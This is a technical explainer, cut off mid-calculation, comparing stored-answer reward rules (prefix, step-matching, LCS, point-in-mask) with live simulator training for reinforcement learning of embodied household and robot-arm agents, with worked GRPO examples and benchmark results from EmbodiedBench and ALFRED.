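# Stored-answer rewards and live simulator interaction in reinforcement learning for embodied agents

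## What is being compared: where the situations, the actions and the reward come from

An embodied agent perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled navigator, or a household robot in a 3D simulator. Researchers now build many of these agents on language models and vision-language models, which also take images as input. One way to train them is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

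With a stored-answer reward, a fixed rule compares the model's output with a correct answer saved in a dataset, and no simulator runs. In live interaction, an environment (usually a simulator) executes the model's actions and returns new camera images and a reward that depends on the results of those actions. Papers tend to call the first "offline" or "rule-based" and the second "online". Live interaction usually takes much more computing time, and researchers disagree about how much it adds.

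### One household task, two levels of action

One instruction in *ALFRED*, a benchmark of household chores (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), is "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." The agent starts in a simulated kitchen and sees only what its camera shows. A high-level planner chooses a sequence of named actions: find a mug, pick it up, find the sink, put the mug down, turn on the tap, turn it off, pick up the mug, find the coffee machine, put the mug down. Lower-level software carries out the walking and grasping for these actions.

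*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes high-level from low-level actions by whether a robot can execute the command directly. "Find a mug" is high-level because it breaks down into many turns, looks and steps. A low-level action for a robot arm is a list of seven numbers: three small displacements, three rotations, and one value that opens or closes the gripper.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) work at this lower level, turning camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder converts the image into vectors, a language model combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder produces a short run of motor commands. The survey lists speeds of one to three commands per second for the 55-billion-parameter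 version of RT-2, an early VLA, and 20 or 50 for the much smaller π0.

The planner above makes nine decisions to wash and place the mug, while an arm controller running at 20 commands per second makes 600 in half a minute. The nine named steps are easy to save and compare with another list, but the 600 commands, each a vector of seven numbers, are harder to use as a correct answer because a slightly different arm path would often have worked just as well.

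### How a reward changes a model

The policy is the trained model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed. Yang and colleagues write it as π(a | L, h), where L is the instruction and h is the history of images and actions so far. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a live-interaction method, uses the same notation. In both works, the reward is 1 if the current state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends on success or at a step limit. This reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of a task, whereas a dense reward also scores steps along the way.

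Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward at all. It trains the model to reproduce a given output y for a prompt x, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), by minimising

$$-\sum_j \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

The output typically comes from a human, a planning program or a stronger model, and the model in training might never have written it. The reinforcement learning compared here instead starts from a rollout, one sampled output of the current policy. A rollout is a single written plan in stored-answer training and a whole episode in live interaction. Learning from these samples is called on-policy because the current version of the model produces them, rather than another model or a dataset.

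After sampling, the algorithm computes the advantage, which is how much better or worse an output did than expected. Training then makes the tokens or actions in that output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting rollouts and making several passes of updates on them. Its main feature is a limit on each update. For every action, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. With the common setting of 0.2, it removes any incentive to push that ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The average score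 was 0.82 with the limit at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit or penalty. PPO usually computes its advantages using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward from a given situation. For a language model, the value function adds a lot of computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically a second model about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train well when only the last token of an output receives a score.

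Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in that same paper, drops the value function. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, scores them all, and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward of output i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

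If the model writes four plans for the mug task and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.43, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. The successful plan therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Every token of a plan receives that plan's advantage, so training lowers the probability of the correct steps at the start of a failed plan as well as the wrong step that made it fail. GRPO then applies PPO's limit on the probability ratio and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model after SFT.

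Two consequences of the formula matter for robot planning. If all four plans get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the model no information about which plan to prefer. The formula also discards the absolute size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a plan that is better by a tenth of a point is reinforced as strongly as the only success in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since advantages come out larger where the spread of rewards is small. The textbook also explains that GRPO runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO (64 in DeepSeekMath) because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

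PPO and GRPO both take rewards as input, so either can be used with a stored answer or with a simulator.

### Three sources for every training example

*DeepSeekMath* writes the updates of SFT, PPO, GRPO and several other training methods in one common form, and classifies the methods by where the data come from, where the reward comes from, and how the algorithm turns the reward into a change of the model. "Data" there covers both the question and the output. That is enough for mathematics, because the question stays the same whatever the model answers. In a kitchen, the next camera image depends on the agent's last action, so it helps to consider separately where the situations come from and where the actions come from.

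| Method | Situations | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset | Dataset | None; the stored output is the target |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Fixed log | Fixed log | Fixed log |
| On-policy training with a stored-answer reward | Dataset | Current policy | Rule that compares the output with a stored answer |
| Live interaction | Starting scene from a task set, then the environment's response to the policy's own actions | Current policy | Computed from what happened in the environment |

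The last two rows of the table show the two approaches compared here. Both get their actions from the same source, but they differ in where the situations and the reward come from. This makes them harder to compare than the usual framing suggests, because an experiment comparing them changes both of those sources at once, and a difference in the results could come from either.

Written as objectives, the contrast looks like this. Stored-answer training maximises

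$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(y,\,y^{*}_{s})\big],$$

where D is the dataset, s a stored situation, y the model's output and y* the saved answer for that situation. Live interaction maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,P)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where τ is a whole episode, P the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. In the first expression the distribution of situations, D, does not depend on the model's parameters θ. In the second it does. A policy that learns to open drawers will see the insides of more drawers.

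Suppose a stored record of the mug task, taken after four actions, has an image of the mug in the sink and a prompt listing those actions, and the model has to write the rest of the plan. If it writes "open the fridge", the rule gives a low score, but no fridge opens, and the model never sees the kitchen with the fridge open and the mug still dirty. Training simply moves on to the next record in the dataset. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, makes one choice, receives one reward and has no influence on the next context. *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, ORBIT, in these terms. It treats the entire remaining plan as a single decision, and notes that ORBIT's tests, unlike its training, run step by step in a simulator. Stored-answer training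 inherently has a distribution mismatch, which is a difference between the situations a policy trains on and those it meets when it acts.

A model that writes a plan makes many decisions, one for each token, but only in a weak sense. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) makes the relevant distinction for training on human preferences, where the "next state" is just the previous text with one more token attached. The model can compute that state by itself, but it does not know in advance the rules that determine what happens in a kitchen after "turn on the tap".

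The word "offline" is ambiguous when applied to stored-answer training. In the older literature, offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, without any new samples from the policy. Stored-answer training draws new samples at every update, including wrong plans that no expert wrote, and learns from those wrong plans through negative advantages. It also lacks something an offline log usually has, which is a record of what followed each action, because the model proposes actions that were never carried out. *DeepSeekMath* uses "online" for any method whose outputs come from the current policy. By that definition ORBIT is an online method, although its title contains the word "offline".

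Some evidence suggests that the source of the actions matters even when the situations stay fixed. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple procedure that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. One version always sampled from the initial model, and the other sampled from the latest model as training updated it. The two performed about equally early in training, but the second later did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and answered text questions, so the result bears on the second column of the table but not the first.

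The four rows do not cover every method. Semi-online methods, for instance, take some situations from data and some from the policy's own behaviour, while learned simulators use a model to predict what the environment would have returned.

### Where the two approaches came from

For language-model agents, live simulator interaction is older than stored-answer rewards. In February 2023, Carta and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model, in a text version of a small grid world. The agent read a description of what was in front of it, chose one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up", and received a sparse reward. Computing the probability of every command at every step was so slow that they had to split the work across several copies of the model.

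Later that year, *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) added camera images. The team kept a language model frozen and trained only small modules that fed in the robot's images and read out its actions. They trained with a version of PPO in simulated homes, on 150,000 instructions. On 1,000 instructions it had not seen, the agent succeeded 42% of the time, against 25% for a conventional recurrent network and 22% for language models used without training. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024) also aligned a language model with its environment without a prepared dataset, but reported that training a PPO agent from scratch takes far less time and computation than fine-tuning a language model.

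In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhai, Bai and colleagues then updated an entire 7-billion-parameter vision-language model this way, on card games and on ALFWorld, a household environment. The model wrote its reasoning and then an action as text, and a program parsed the action and passed it to the environment. If the text contained no legal action, the program picked one at random. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the written reasoning.

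The stored-answer approach came from mathematics, where checking a final answer is easy. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* still used a trained model to score the outputs. A simpler variant followed, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO in this form. In 2025 researchers applied the idea to robots by replacing the mathematical answer with an expert's action sequence. ORBIT takes this approach. Its first version appeared that year as Reinforced Reasoning, and its code repository still uses that name. In October 2025 Chen and colleagues objected that most reinforcement learning for embodied agents either used only static question-and-answer datasets or dealt with one level of action in isolation.

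### The simulators and the benchmarks

Much of the evidence on household planning rests on ALFRED, both as a source of stored answers and as the basis for tests. It runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms, and uses 120 scenes divided equally among kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Shridhar and colleagues generated 8,055 expert demonstrations, about 50 steps long on average, and paid crowd workers to describe them, which gave 25,743 English instructions. There are seven types of task. *AgentSpec* (2026), which still tests agents on ALFRED, uses one example of each:

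- place a bat on the bed
- put two pillows on the sofa
- put a heated apple in the fridge
- cool bread and place it on the countertop
- clean a mug and place it on the coffee machine
- examine a pencil under a desk lamp
- place a box containing keys on a chair

When ALFRED is used as an answer key, the answers come from a planning program that has complete information about the room. The agent sees only through its camera, so it would have to look for a mug whose location the program already has. Each combination of task, objects and room has three demonstrations, which start from different random positions. Some actions are irreversible, so an agent that slices the only apple in the kitchen can no longer deliver a whole one. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) explains that the benchmark compares the final states of the objects with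 their final states in the expert's demonstration, so a plan can differ from the expert's at every step and still succeed.

EmbodiedBench, the work of Yang and colleagues, is where stored-answer and live methods most often meet. It contains 1,128 test tasks in four environments.

| Environment | Built on | Actions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | ALFRED and AI2-THOR | 171 to 298 named actions, depending on the objects present | 300, in six subsets of 50 |
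| EB-Habitat | Language Rearrangement and the Habitat 2.0 simulator | 70 named skills | 300, in six subsets of 50 |
| EB-Navigation | AI2-THOR | Eight small moves, turns and camera tilts | 300, in five subsets of 60 |
| EB-Manipulation | VLMBench, a set of robot-arm tasks | Seven-number arm commands | 228, in four subsets of 48 and one of 36 |

Szot and colleagues created the Language Rearrangement instructions for their 2023 experiments. In EB-ALFRED the agent can ask to find any object by name, but in EB-Habitat it can navigate only to furniture and other places where objects may lie, so it has to visit these one after another until it finds the object.

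The subsets differ in what makes their tasks difficult. Base tasks need a simple sequence of actions, with low to medium difficulty. Common Sense tasks refer to objects indirectly, for example by describing a refrigerator as something that keeps food fresh for several days. Complex Instruction tasks place the request in a longer text, some of it irrelevant. Spatial Awareness tasks identify objects by their position relative to others, and Visual Appearance tasks identify them by colour or shape. Long Horizon tasks in EB-ALFRED typically need more than 15 actions. EB-Navigation has no Spatial Awareness subset, and EB-Manipulation has no Long Horizon subset.

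All of these tests are interactive. The agent receives an image and text feedback on whether its last action was valid. It may propose several actions at once, and after a failure it plans again from the new state. A model trained only on stored situations must therefore handle the results of its own mistakes during testing.

Much of the training research uses small models because they did poorly in early results on EB-ALFRED. Chen and colleagues cite a success rate of 64.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model of the time, against 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that ORBIT later used as its starting point. Averages from different papers are not always directly comparable. Wu and colleagues average over five of the benchmark's six subsets, leaving out Long Horizon, which Yang and colleagues found to be the hardest.

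## How a stored answer becomes a reward

In stored-answer training, the model learns about a task only through the scoring rule R(y, y*). The rule scores only the final answer, and most methods add a small reward for text in the required format. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer has no separate score and receives the advantage of the whole output.

Comparing the model's answer with the stored one is easy when a question has one right answer, as in multiple choice, and gets harder as the number of right answers grows. "Point to a free spot on the table" has thousands of right answers, and the steps of a household task can often be done in several orders.

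### Exact match on a multiple-choice option

*Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned recordings of a simulated robot arm into multiple-choice questions. The recordings were 50 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as picking up a cup or taking the lid off a saucepan. Existing software marked the waypoints, the positions where the arm's path changes sharply or the arm finishes part of the task. The main question gives the model a camera image and the gripper's current x, y and z coordinates and asks which of four positions is the next waypoint. The three wrong options are random positions within the arm's range.

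Two other types of question support this one. In the first, the model chooses the gripper's current position, again from four options. In the second, it chooses the movement that leads towards the next waypoint, from options such as "move up". A simple rule converts the change in coordinates into the correct movement, adding "slightly" for any axis where the change is at most half the largest change. Each prompt also gives the position of a fixed point such as the table's centre, the direction of each axis and the size of the gripper, because coordinates are hard for a model to infer from an image alone. There are about 2,500 questions of each type. The model receives the answer reward only if its option exactly matches the stored one, and a separate format reward for correctly marking off its reasoning and answer.

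Multiple choice makes the answers in a group more likely to get different rewards, which GRPO needs in order to learn. If the model had to match coordinates exactly, nearly every answer would score 0. With four options, even a model that guesses at random produces both right and wrong answers in about 76% of groups of five, the group size Kim and colleagues used. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

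They also tried partial credit for written coordinates. This reward was 1 minus the summed errors along the three axes, with a minimum of 0, so an answer off by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 earns 0.8. To compare the reward rules, they tested the trained models on open questions about movement and spatial relations, and GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 3.

| Question types in training | Distance reward | Multiple choice |
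|---|---|---|
| Next waypoint | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Next waypoint and current position | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| All three types | None reported | 1.14 |

The distance reward did better on one type of question and worse on two, but the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. In three runs of the full method with different random seeds, the movement score was 0.76, 0.64 and 0.54, against 0.58 before training. The 1.14 in the table comes from the run that scored 0.76. The spatial score rose more consistently, from 1.40 to between 1.51 and 1.66. Training on these questions therefore seems to help with spatial questions, but the evidence that multiple choice works better than a distance reward is weak.

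The model also improved a little at controlling an arm. On EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks, where it has to write full seven-number commands, its success rate rose from 8.9% to 11.7%, about six more tasks out of 228. Two versions that Kim and colleagues trained with SFT to predict the next waypoint completed none of the tasks.

### Points, boxes and motion traces

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer by marking points on an image. Separate motion-planning software then turns the points into arm movements. SFT suits this kind of question badly because many answers can be equally good. If the instruction is to mark an empty space, for example, SFT teaches the model to reproduce the one point in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues instead store each question with the information a program needs to check an answer, and call these "question-verification"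 pairs.

For a question about where an object is, the stored answer is a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. The reward is 1 if the model's point falls inside the mask and 0 otherwise. For a question about a functional part, such as the part of a knife to hold, the stored answer is a box around that part, and the point has to fall inside the box. Any point inside the mask or box earns the full reward, so the rule accepts many answers without listing them.

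A reward of 0 or 1 gives no guidance to a model whose points all miss. For questions about where to place an object, Yuan and colleagues therefore add a distance reward. If d is the distance in pixels from the model's point to the centre of the correct region, this reward is

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right)\right).$$

The distance reward, which guides the model towards the region, equals 1 up to a distance of D_min from the region's centre, then falls linearly to 0 at D_max. The total reward for a placement question is 0.1 for correct format, 0.2 times the distance reward, and 0.7 for landing inside the region. If D_min is 10 pixels and D_max is 110, a correctly formatted point 60 pixels from the centre earns 0.9 if it is inside the region and 0.2 if it is outside.

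The model also learns to draw a trace, a series of points that shows how an object should move. To make the stored traces, GPT-4o picks out the object that matters in a recorded robot video, tracking software follows it, and the program reduces its path to eight evenly spaced points. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this chain of models introduces errors, and they filter the results with rules that they refined against a hand-labelled test set. The reward depends on the root mean square error between the model's trace and the stored one, after interpolation gives both the same number of points T:

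$$d_{\text{RMSE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - p^{*}_t\rVert^2}$$

A trace that runs 40 pixels to one side of the stored trace along its whole length has an error of 40. Two thresholds then convert the error into a reward between 0 and 1, as they do for single points.

The trace rule can penalize valid traces, a problem the mask avoids, because it measures the distance from one recorded path. If the robot in the recording carried a cup around the right side of a vase, a trace around the left side scores badly even if it is equally safe. The placement regions have a milder form of this problem. The program takes each region from where the object ended up in the last frame of a demonstration, so the region can leave out other places that fit the instruction.

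Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT on two sets of placement questions, with and without written reasoning.

| Training | Written reasoning | Where2Place | VABench-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| SFT | Yes | 41.3% | 47.7% |
| SFT | No | 36.9% | 50.5% |

Reinforcement learning added 10 to 26 points, far more than written reasoning did. This is consistent with a benefit from accepting any point in the region, but the reward rule may not explain the gain. The reinforcement learning runs also learned from the model's own answers, and no run combined those answers with a reward for matching a single stored point.

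### How ORBIT scores a plan

For a household planner, the stored answer is a reference plan, the expert's sequence of actions. ORBIT, the method of Wu and colleagues, takes its reference plans from ALFRED and splits each expert trajectory of k steps into k training samples. This yields 43,898 samples, each containing the instruction, the expert's actions so far, and the current camera image. The model has to write all the remaining actions at once, and the program compares them with the expert's.

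Suppose the task is to put a mug and a plate on the table, and the reference plan moves the mug first:

1. find a mug
2. pick up the mug
3. find a table
4. put down the object in hand
5. find a plate
6. pick up the plate
7. find a table
8. put down the object in hand

In the first sample, the agent sees the starting scene and must give all eight actions. In the fifth, it sees the room with the mug already on the table and a list of the four completed actions, and must give the other four. In the eighth, it must give one action.

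The comparison starts at the first action and stops at the first mismatch. If the first n actions match and the reference for that sample has k actions, the accuracy reward is

$$R_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{n(n+1)}{k(k+1)}.$$

The nth correct action adds 2n/(k(k+1)) to the reward, so later actions are worth more. In the first sample, where k is 8, the first correct action adds 0.03, four correct actions give a total of 0.28, and the eighth adds 0.22, bringing the total to 1. In the eighth sample, k is 1, so the reward is 1 if the single action matches exactly and 0 otherwise.

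Wu and colleagues add a format reward of up to 0.5. The model must return four fields: a description of the scene, its reasoning, a plan in words, and an executable plan in which every step has an action number and an action name. *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of ORBIT, gave 0.125 for including all the fields, up to 0.125 for well-formed steps, and up to 0.25 for steps whose number and name match in the list of permitted actions. The 2026 version keeps the maximum at 0.5 but gives half of it for the presence of the fields. The first version also subtracted 0.25 if the model wrote extra steps when the reference had only one. The formula has no such penalty for longer references, so a plan that matches the whole reference and then adds more steps still earns 1.

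Training starts with SFT on the successful outputs of a larger model, followed by GRPO with eight sampled plans per prompt. A filter discards any prompt for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the plans earn a perfect reward, so at least one and at most seven of the eight must be perfect. A group in which every plan is partly right therefore never reaches the update, and partial credit only ranks the imperfect plans in groups that also contain an exact copy of the reference.

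### Step matching and the longest common subsequence

*RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) objects that a prefix rule ignores recovery. The rule stops comparing at the first mistake, even if the plan later completes the task. On tasks with dozens of steps, this leaves most plans with very little reward. The paper also argues that step matching, which counts the actions that agree with the reference step by step, gives credit for the right actions in the wrong order, such as placing an object before picking it up. That objection applies best to a rule that counts shared actions wherever they occur. A strict position-by-position comparison does penalise a wrong order, but one extra step near the start misaligns all the later ones.

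Their own rule uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds its length by filling in a table. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i actions of the model's plan and the first j actions of the reference, then

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i=0 \text{ or } j=0\\ L(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if action } i \text{ equals reference action } j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\ L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

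The accuracy reward is the final length divided by the reference length. The total reward is 0.8 times the accuracy reward plus 0.2 times a format score, which checks much the same things as ORBIT's. The format score was already about 0.95 after SFT and reached nearly 1.0 within about 20 updates, so after that it could hardly affect which plan in a group scored highest. The LCS reward rose from 0.30 to 0.80 over the full training run.

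The table below shows the scores of five plans for the mug and plate under each accuracy rule. Each score is the number of matched steps divided by eight, the number of steps in the reference.

| Plan | Does it complete the task? | Prefix (ORBIT) | Step matching | LCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plate first, then mug | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An unnecessary "find a sink", then the reference | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
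| Reference without its last step | No | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Reference without "pick up the mug" | No | 0.03 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The plate-first plan is as good as the reference, but it begins with a different action, so its matching prefix has length 0. LCS gives it half the reward, because either the mug half or the plate half can match, but not both. Step matching also gives 0.5, because the two "find a table" steps and the two "put down" steps are in the same positions in both plans. That score would drop to 0.25 if the "put down" steps named the object, as the final step does in ORBIT's references for reinforcement learning (e.g. "Put handtowel").

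The plan without its last step leaves the agent at the table, still holding the plate. All three rules assign this failed plan a higher reward than the plate-first plan, which succeeds.

LCS is the only one of the three rules that does not penalize the harmless detour to the sink. It also gives the plan that never picks up the mug a higher score than the other two rules do, because it deducts one eighth for each missing step, whether or not later steps depend on it. The prefix rule gives that plan almost no credit, which is closer to how the plan would fare in a kitchen. But the prefix rule stops counting at any difference from the stored answer, even a harmless one.

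LCS gives the plate-first plan 0.5 rather than 0, but GRPO can cancel out that gain. For example, a group of eight plans might include two that copy the reference, three that leave out the last step and three that put the plate first, all with the same format reward.

| Plans in the group | Advantage with the prefix rule | Advantage with LCS |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies | +1.07 | +1.11 |
| Three without the last step | +0.55 | +0.52 |
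| Three with the plate first | −1.26 | −1.26 |

Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, the two rules have almost the same effect here. Both make the failed plans more likely and the successful plate-first plans less likely. LCS makes a real difference only where it changes the ranking of the plans, as it does for the plan with the detour.

Cutting the trajectory into samples reduces this problem because the choice of order is open only in the first two samples. In the remaining six, the recorded history already has the mug in the agent's hand, so the plate can no longer come first and there are far fewer reasonable alternatives.

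### What the ablations found

Liu and colleagues tested the three rules on EB-ALFRED. Every run started from the same 3-billion-parameter model after SFT and used the same data, number of updates and format reward. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Accuracy rule | Average | Base | Common Sense | Complex Instruction | Visual Appearance | Spatial Awareness | Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
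| None (after SFT) | 42.0 | 48 | 44 | 58 | 38 | 38 | 26 |
| Step matching | 43.7 | 52 | 56 | 54 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Prefix | 48.3 | 62 | 52 | 58 | 46 | 38 | 34 |
| LCS | 55.3 | 62 | 56 | 64 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

LCS matched or beat the prefix rule on every subset. The largest gap was on Long Horizon tasks, where the LCS model completed 25 of the 50 and the prefix model 17. The model trained with step matching did slightly worse on these tasks than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because a long plan offers more chances for one extra step to throw off the rest. Over all 300 tasks, the LCS model completed 21 more than the prefix model. The difference is sizeable, but Liu and colleagues report only one result for each rule, and LCS is their own method.

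Their training settings may also have favoured LCS. *RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists 80 updates with five sampled plans per prompt, but no filter like ORBIT's. Without such a filter, the model also trains on groups that contain no perfect plan. If five long plans all go wrong early, the prefix rule gives them nearly equal rewards close to 0, and small differences in format can decide their ranking. LCS still gives a mostly correct plan a higher reward than a poor one. ORBIT's filter would remove these groups, which might reduce the advantage of LCS. No published study has compared the two rewards with this filter.

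Wu and colleagues ran their own comparison, which did not include LCS. They tested the quadratic prefix rule against a linear one, n/k, and against two rules that use an embedding model to turn plans into vectors. One compares the angle between the vectors (cosine similarity), and the other measures how much it would take to transform one set of vectors into the other (optimal transport). The quadratic rule did best. They suggest that the embedding rules reward spurious similarities. For example, "turn on the faucet" and "turn off the faucet" probably have similar vectors although they have opposite effects. The linear and quadratic rules always rank plans in the same order, so any difference between their results must come from the spacing of the rewards.

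They also varied the weights of the accuracy and format rewards. The standard mixture, with a maximum of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for format, did better than either the reverse weighting or accuracy alone. Rewarding format alone produced no meaningful gain.

Another of their experiments suggests that the exact form of the prefix rule matters less than these comparisons imply. They trained one version of ORBIT to predict only the next action, which reduces the accuracy reward to an exact match. Reinforcement learning raised this version's average on EB-ALFRED from 49.6% after SFT to 69.7%, while the version that writes whole plans rose from 57.3% to 72.4%. The exact-match rule therefore produced the larger gain over SFT, and scoring whole plans added less than three points to the final result.

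The model's quality before reinforcement learning also strongly affects its final success rate. In 2025 Wu and colleagues used the same accuracy formula, and success on the Base subset rose from 34% after SFT to 54%. In the 2026 version it rose from 62.7% to 86%. The gains were similar, at 20 and 23 points, so the second model's higher final score came mainly from its higher starting point. The SFT dataset had grown from about 4,000 samples to 8,839 between the two versions.

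Both teams also checked whether the model could learn as much by copying the reference plans. Liu and colleagues used their full training set, made up mostly of ALFRED plans, for SFT on the original model, which then averaged 6.0%. The same set gave 55.3% when it supplied the rewards after a first stage of SFT on examples close to the benchmark. Only the second run had that first stage, so the runs differ in more than how they used the plans. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison. After the first stage, they trained one copy of the model with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, on the same trajectories. On EB-ALFRED, more SFT reached 66.8% and reinforcement learning 72.4%. On EB-Habitat, which neither copy had seen in training, reinforcement learning scored about twice as high as SFT, at 22.4% against 11.6%.

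### Damaged and missing references

A rule that compares plans with a reference depends on the quality of the reference. Wu and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant actions and unnecessary navigation loops into some of ORBIT's reference plans before reinforcement learning. In separate runs, they kept the references intact but used only a random part of them. As in their other results, the averages leave out Long Horizon. The last column compares each result with the 57.3% the model reached after SFT alone.

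| References | Average success | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| All, intact | 72.4% | 15.1 |
| 10% damaged | 69.6% | 12.3 |
| 20% damaged | 64.0% | 6.7 |
| Random 50% of the data | 68.4% | 11.1 |
| Random 20% of the data | 65.2% | 7.9 |

Wu and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, and it is relative to the score of 72.4%, which falls by 11.6% when a fifth of the references are damaged. But the same damage removes more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The drops are also larger than the normal variation between runs. Five runs with intact references and different random seeds averaged 72.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

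The model did slightly better with a fifth of the data, all of it intact, than with all the data when a fifth of it was damaged. The prefix rule helps explain why damaged references do so much harm. If a damaged reference begins with a pointless trip to the sink, a model that goes straight to the mug scores 0, while a model that copies the detour gets credit for it. Dataset builders would probably do better to discard doubtful references than to keep them for the sake of size.

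The damage test doesn't quite show that ORBIT can cope with tasks that have several valid solutions, although Wu and colleagues offer it as evidence of this, in line with a theoretical bound they derive. The test inserts detours that make a reference worse, whereas the plate-first problem arises when a good reference is only one of several valid plans. Replacing some references with equally short plans in a different order would test how ORBIT handles that case, as would scoring each sampled plan against all the valid orders and taking the best match, but ORBIT's experiments include neither.

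## How live interaction produces a reward and an update

A simulator can carry out the plate-first plan, which the stored-answer rules judged incorrectly, and a program can then check whether both objects are on the table. But the reward now depends on a long chain of the agent's own actions, and a weak agent may go through hundreds of episodes without completing a task. Most of the design work in live training addresses this problem.

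### One episode, turn by turn

ERA, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model in the simulated homes of EB-ALFRED. If the instruction is to wash a mug and put it in the coffee maker, each turn of the episode goes like this:

1. The simulator renders the view from the agent's camera. The prompt combines this image with the instruction and a short record of the previous turn.
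2. The model writes a description of what it sees, a reflection on what has happened so far and a plan, followed by one action, such as "pick up the mug".
3. A program extracts the action from the text and passes it to the simulator, which tries to execute it.
4. The simulator returns a new image and a line of feedback. If the action failed because the agent was already holding a sponge, the feedback gives that reason.
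5. A program compares the state of the simulated home with the task's goal conditions and computes the reward for the turn. The episode ends if all the conditions hold or if the agent has used up its 30 turns.

Chen and colleagues run 50 episodes in parallel with the model's parameters fixed, then update the model on the collected turns and use the updated model for the next 50. They do this 15 times, so live training on EB-ALFRED covers roughly 750 episodes.

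The loop for robot arms is almost the same. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes models that output motor commands in chunks of several. The simulator executes the whole chunk before it returns the next image, so the model cannot react to anything that happens while the chunk runs.

### Why a success-only reward gives little to learn from

Suppose an agent that is rewarded only for success completes 5% of its episodes, and GRPO samples eight episodes per task. The probability that all eight fail is

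$$(1-0.05)^8 \approx 0.66.$$

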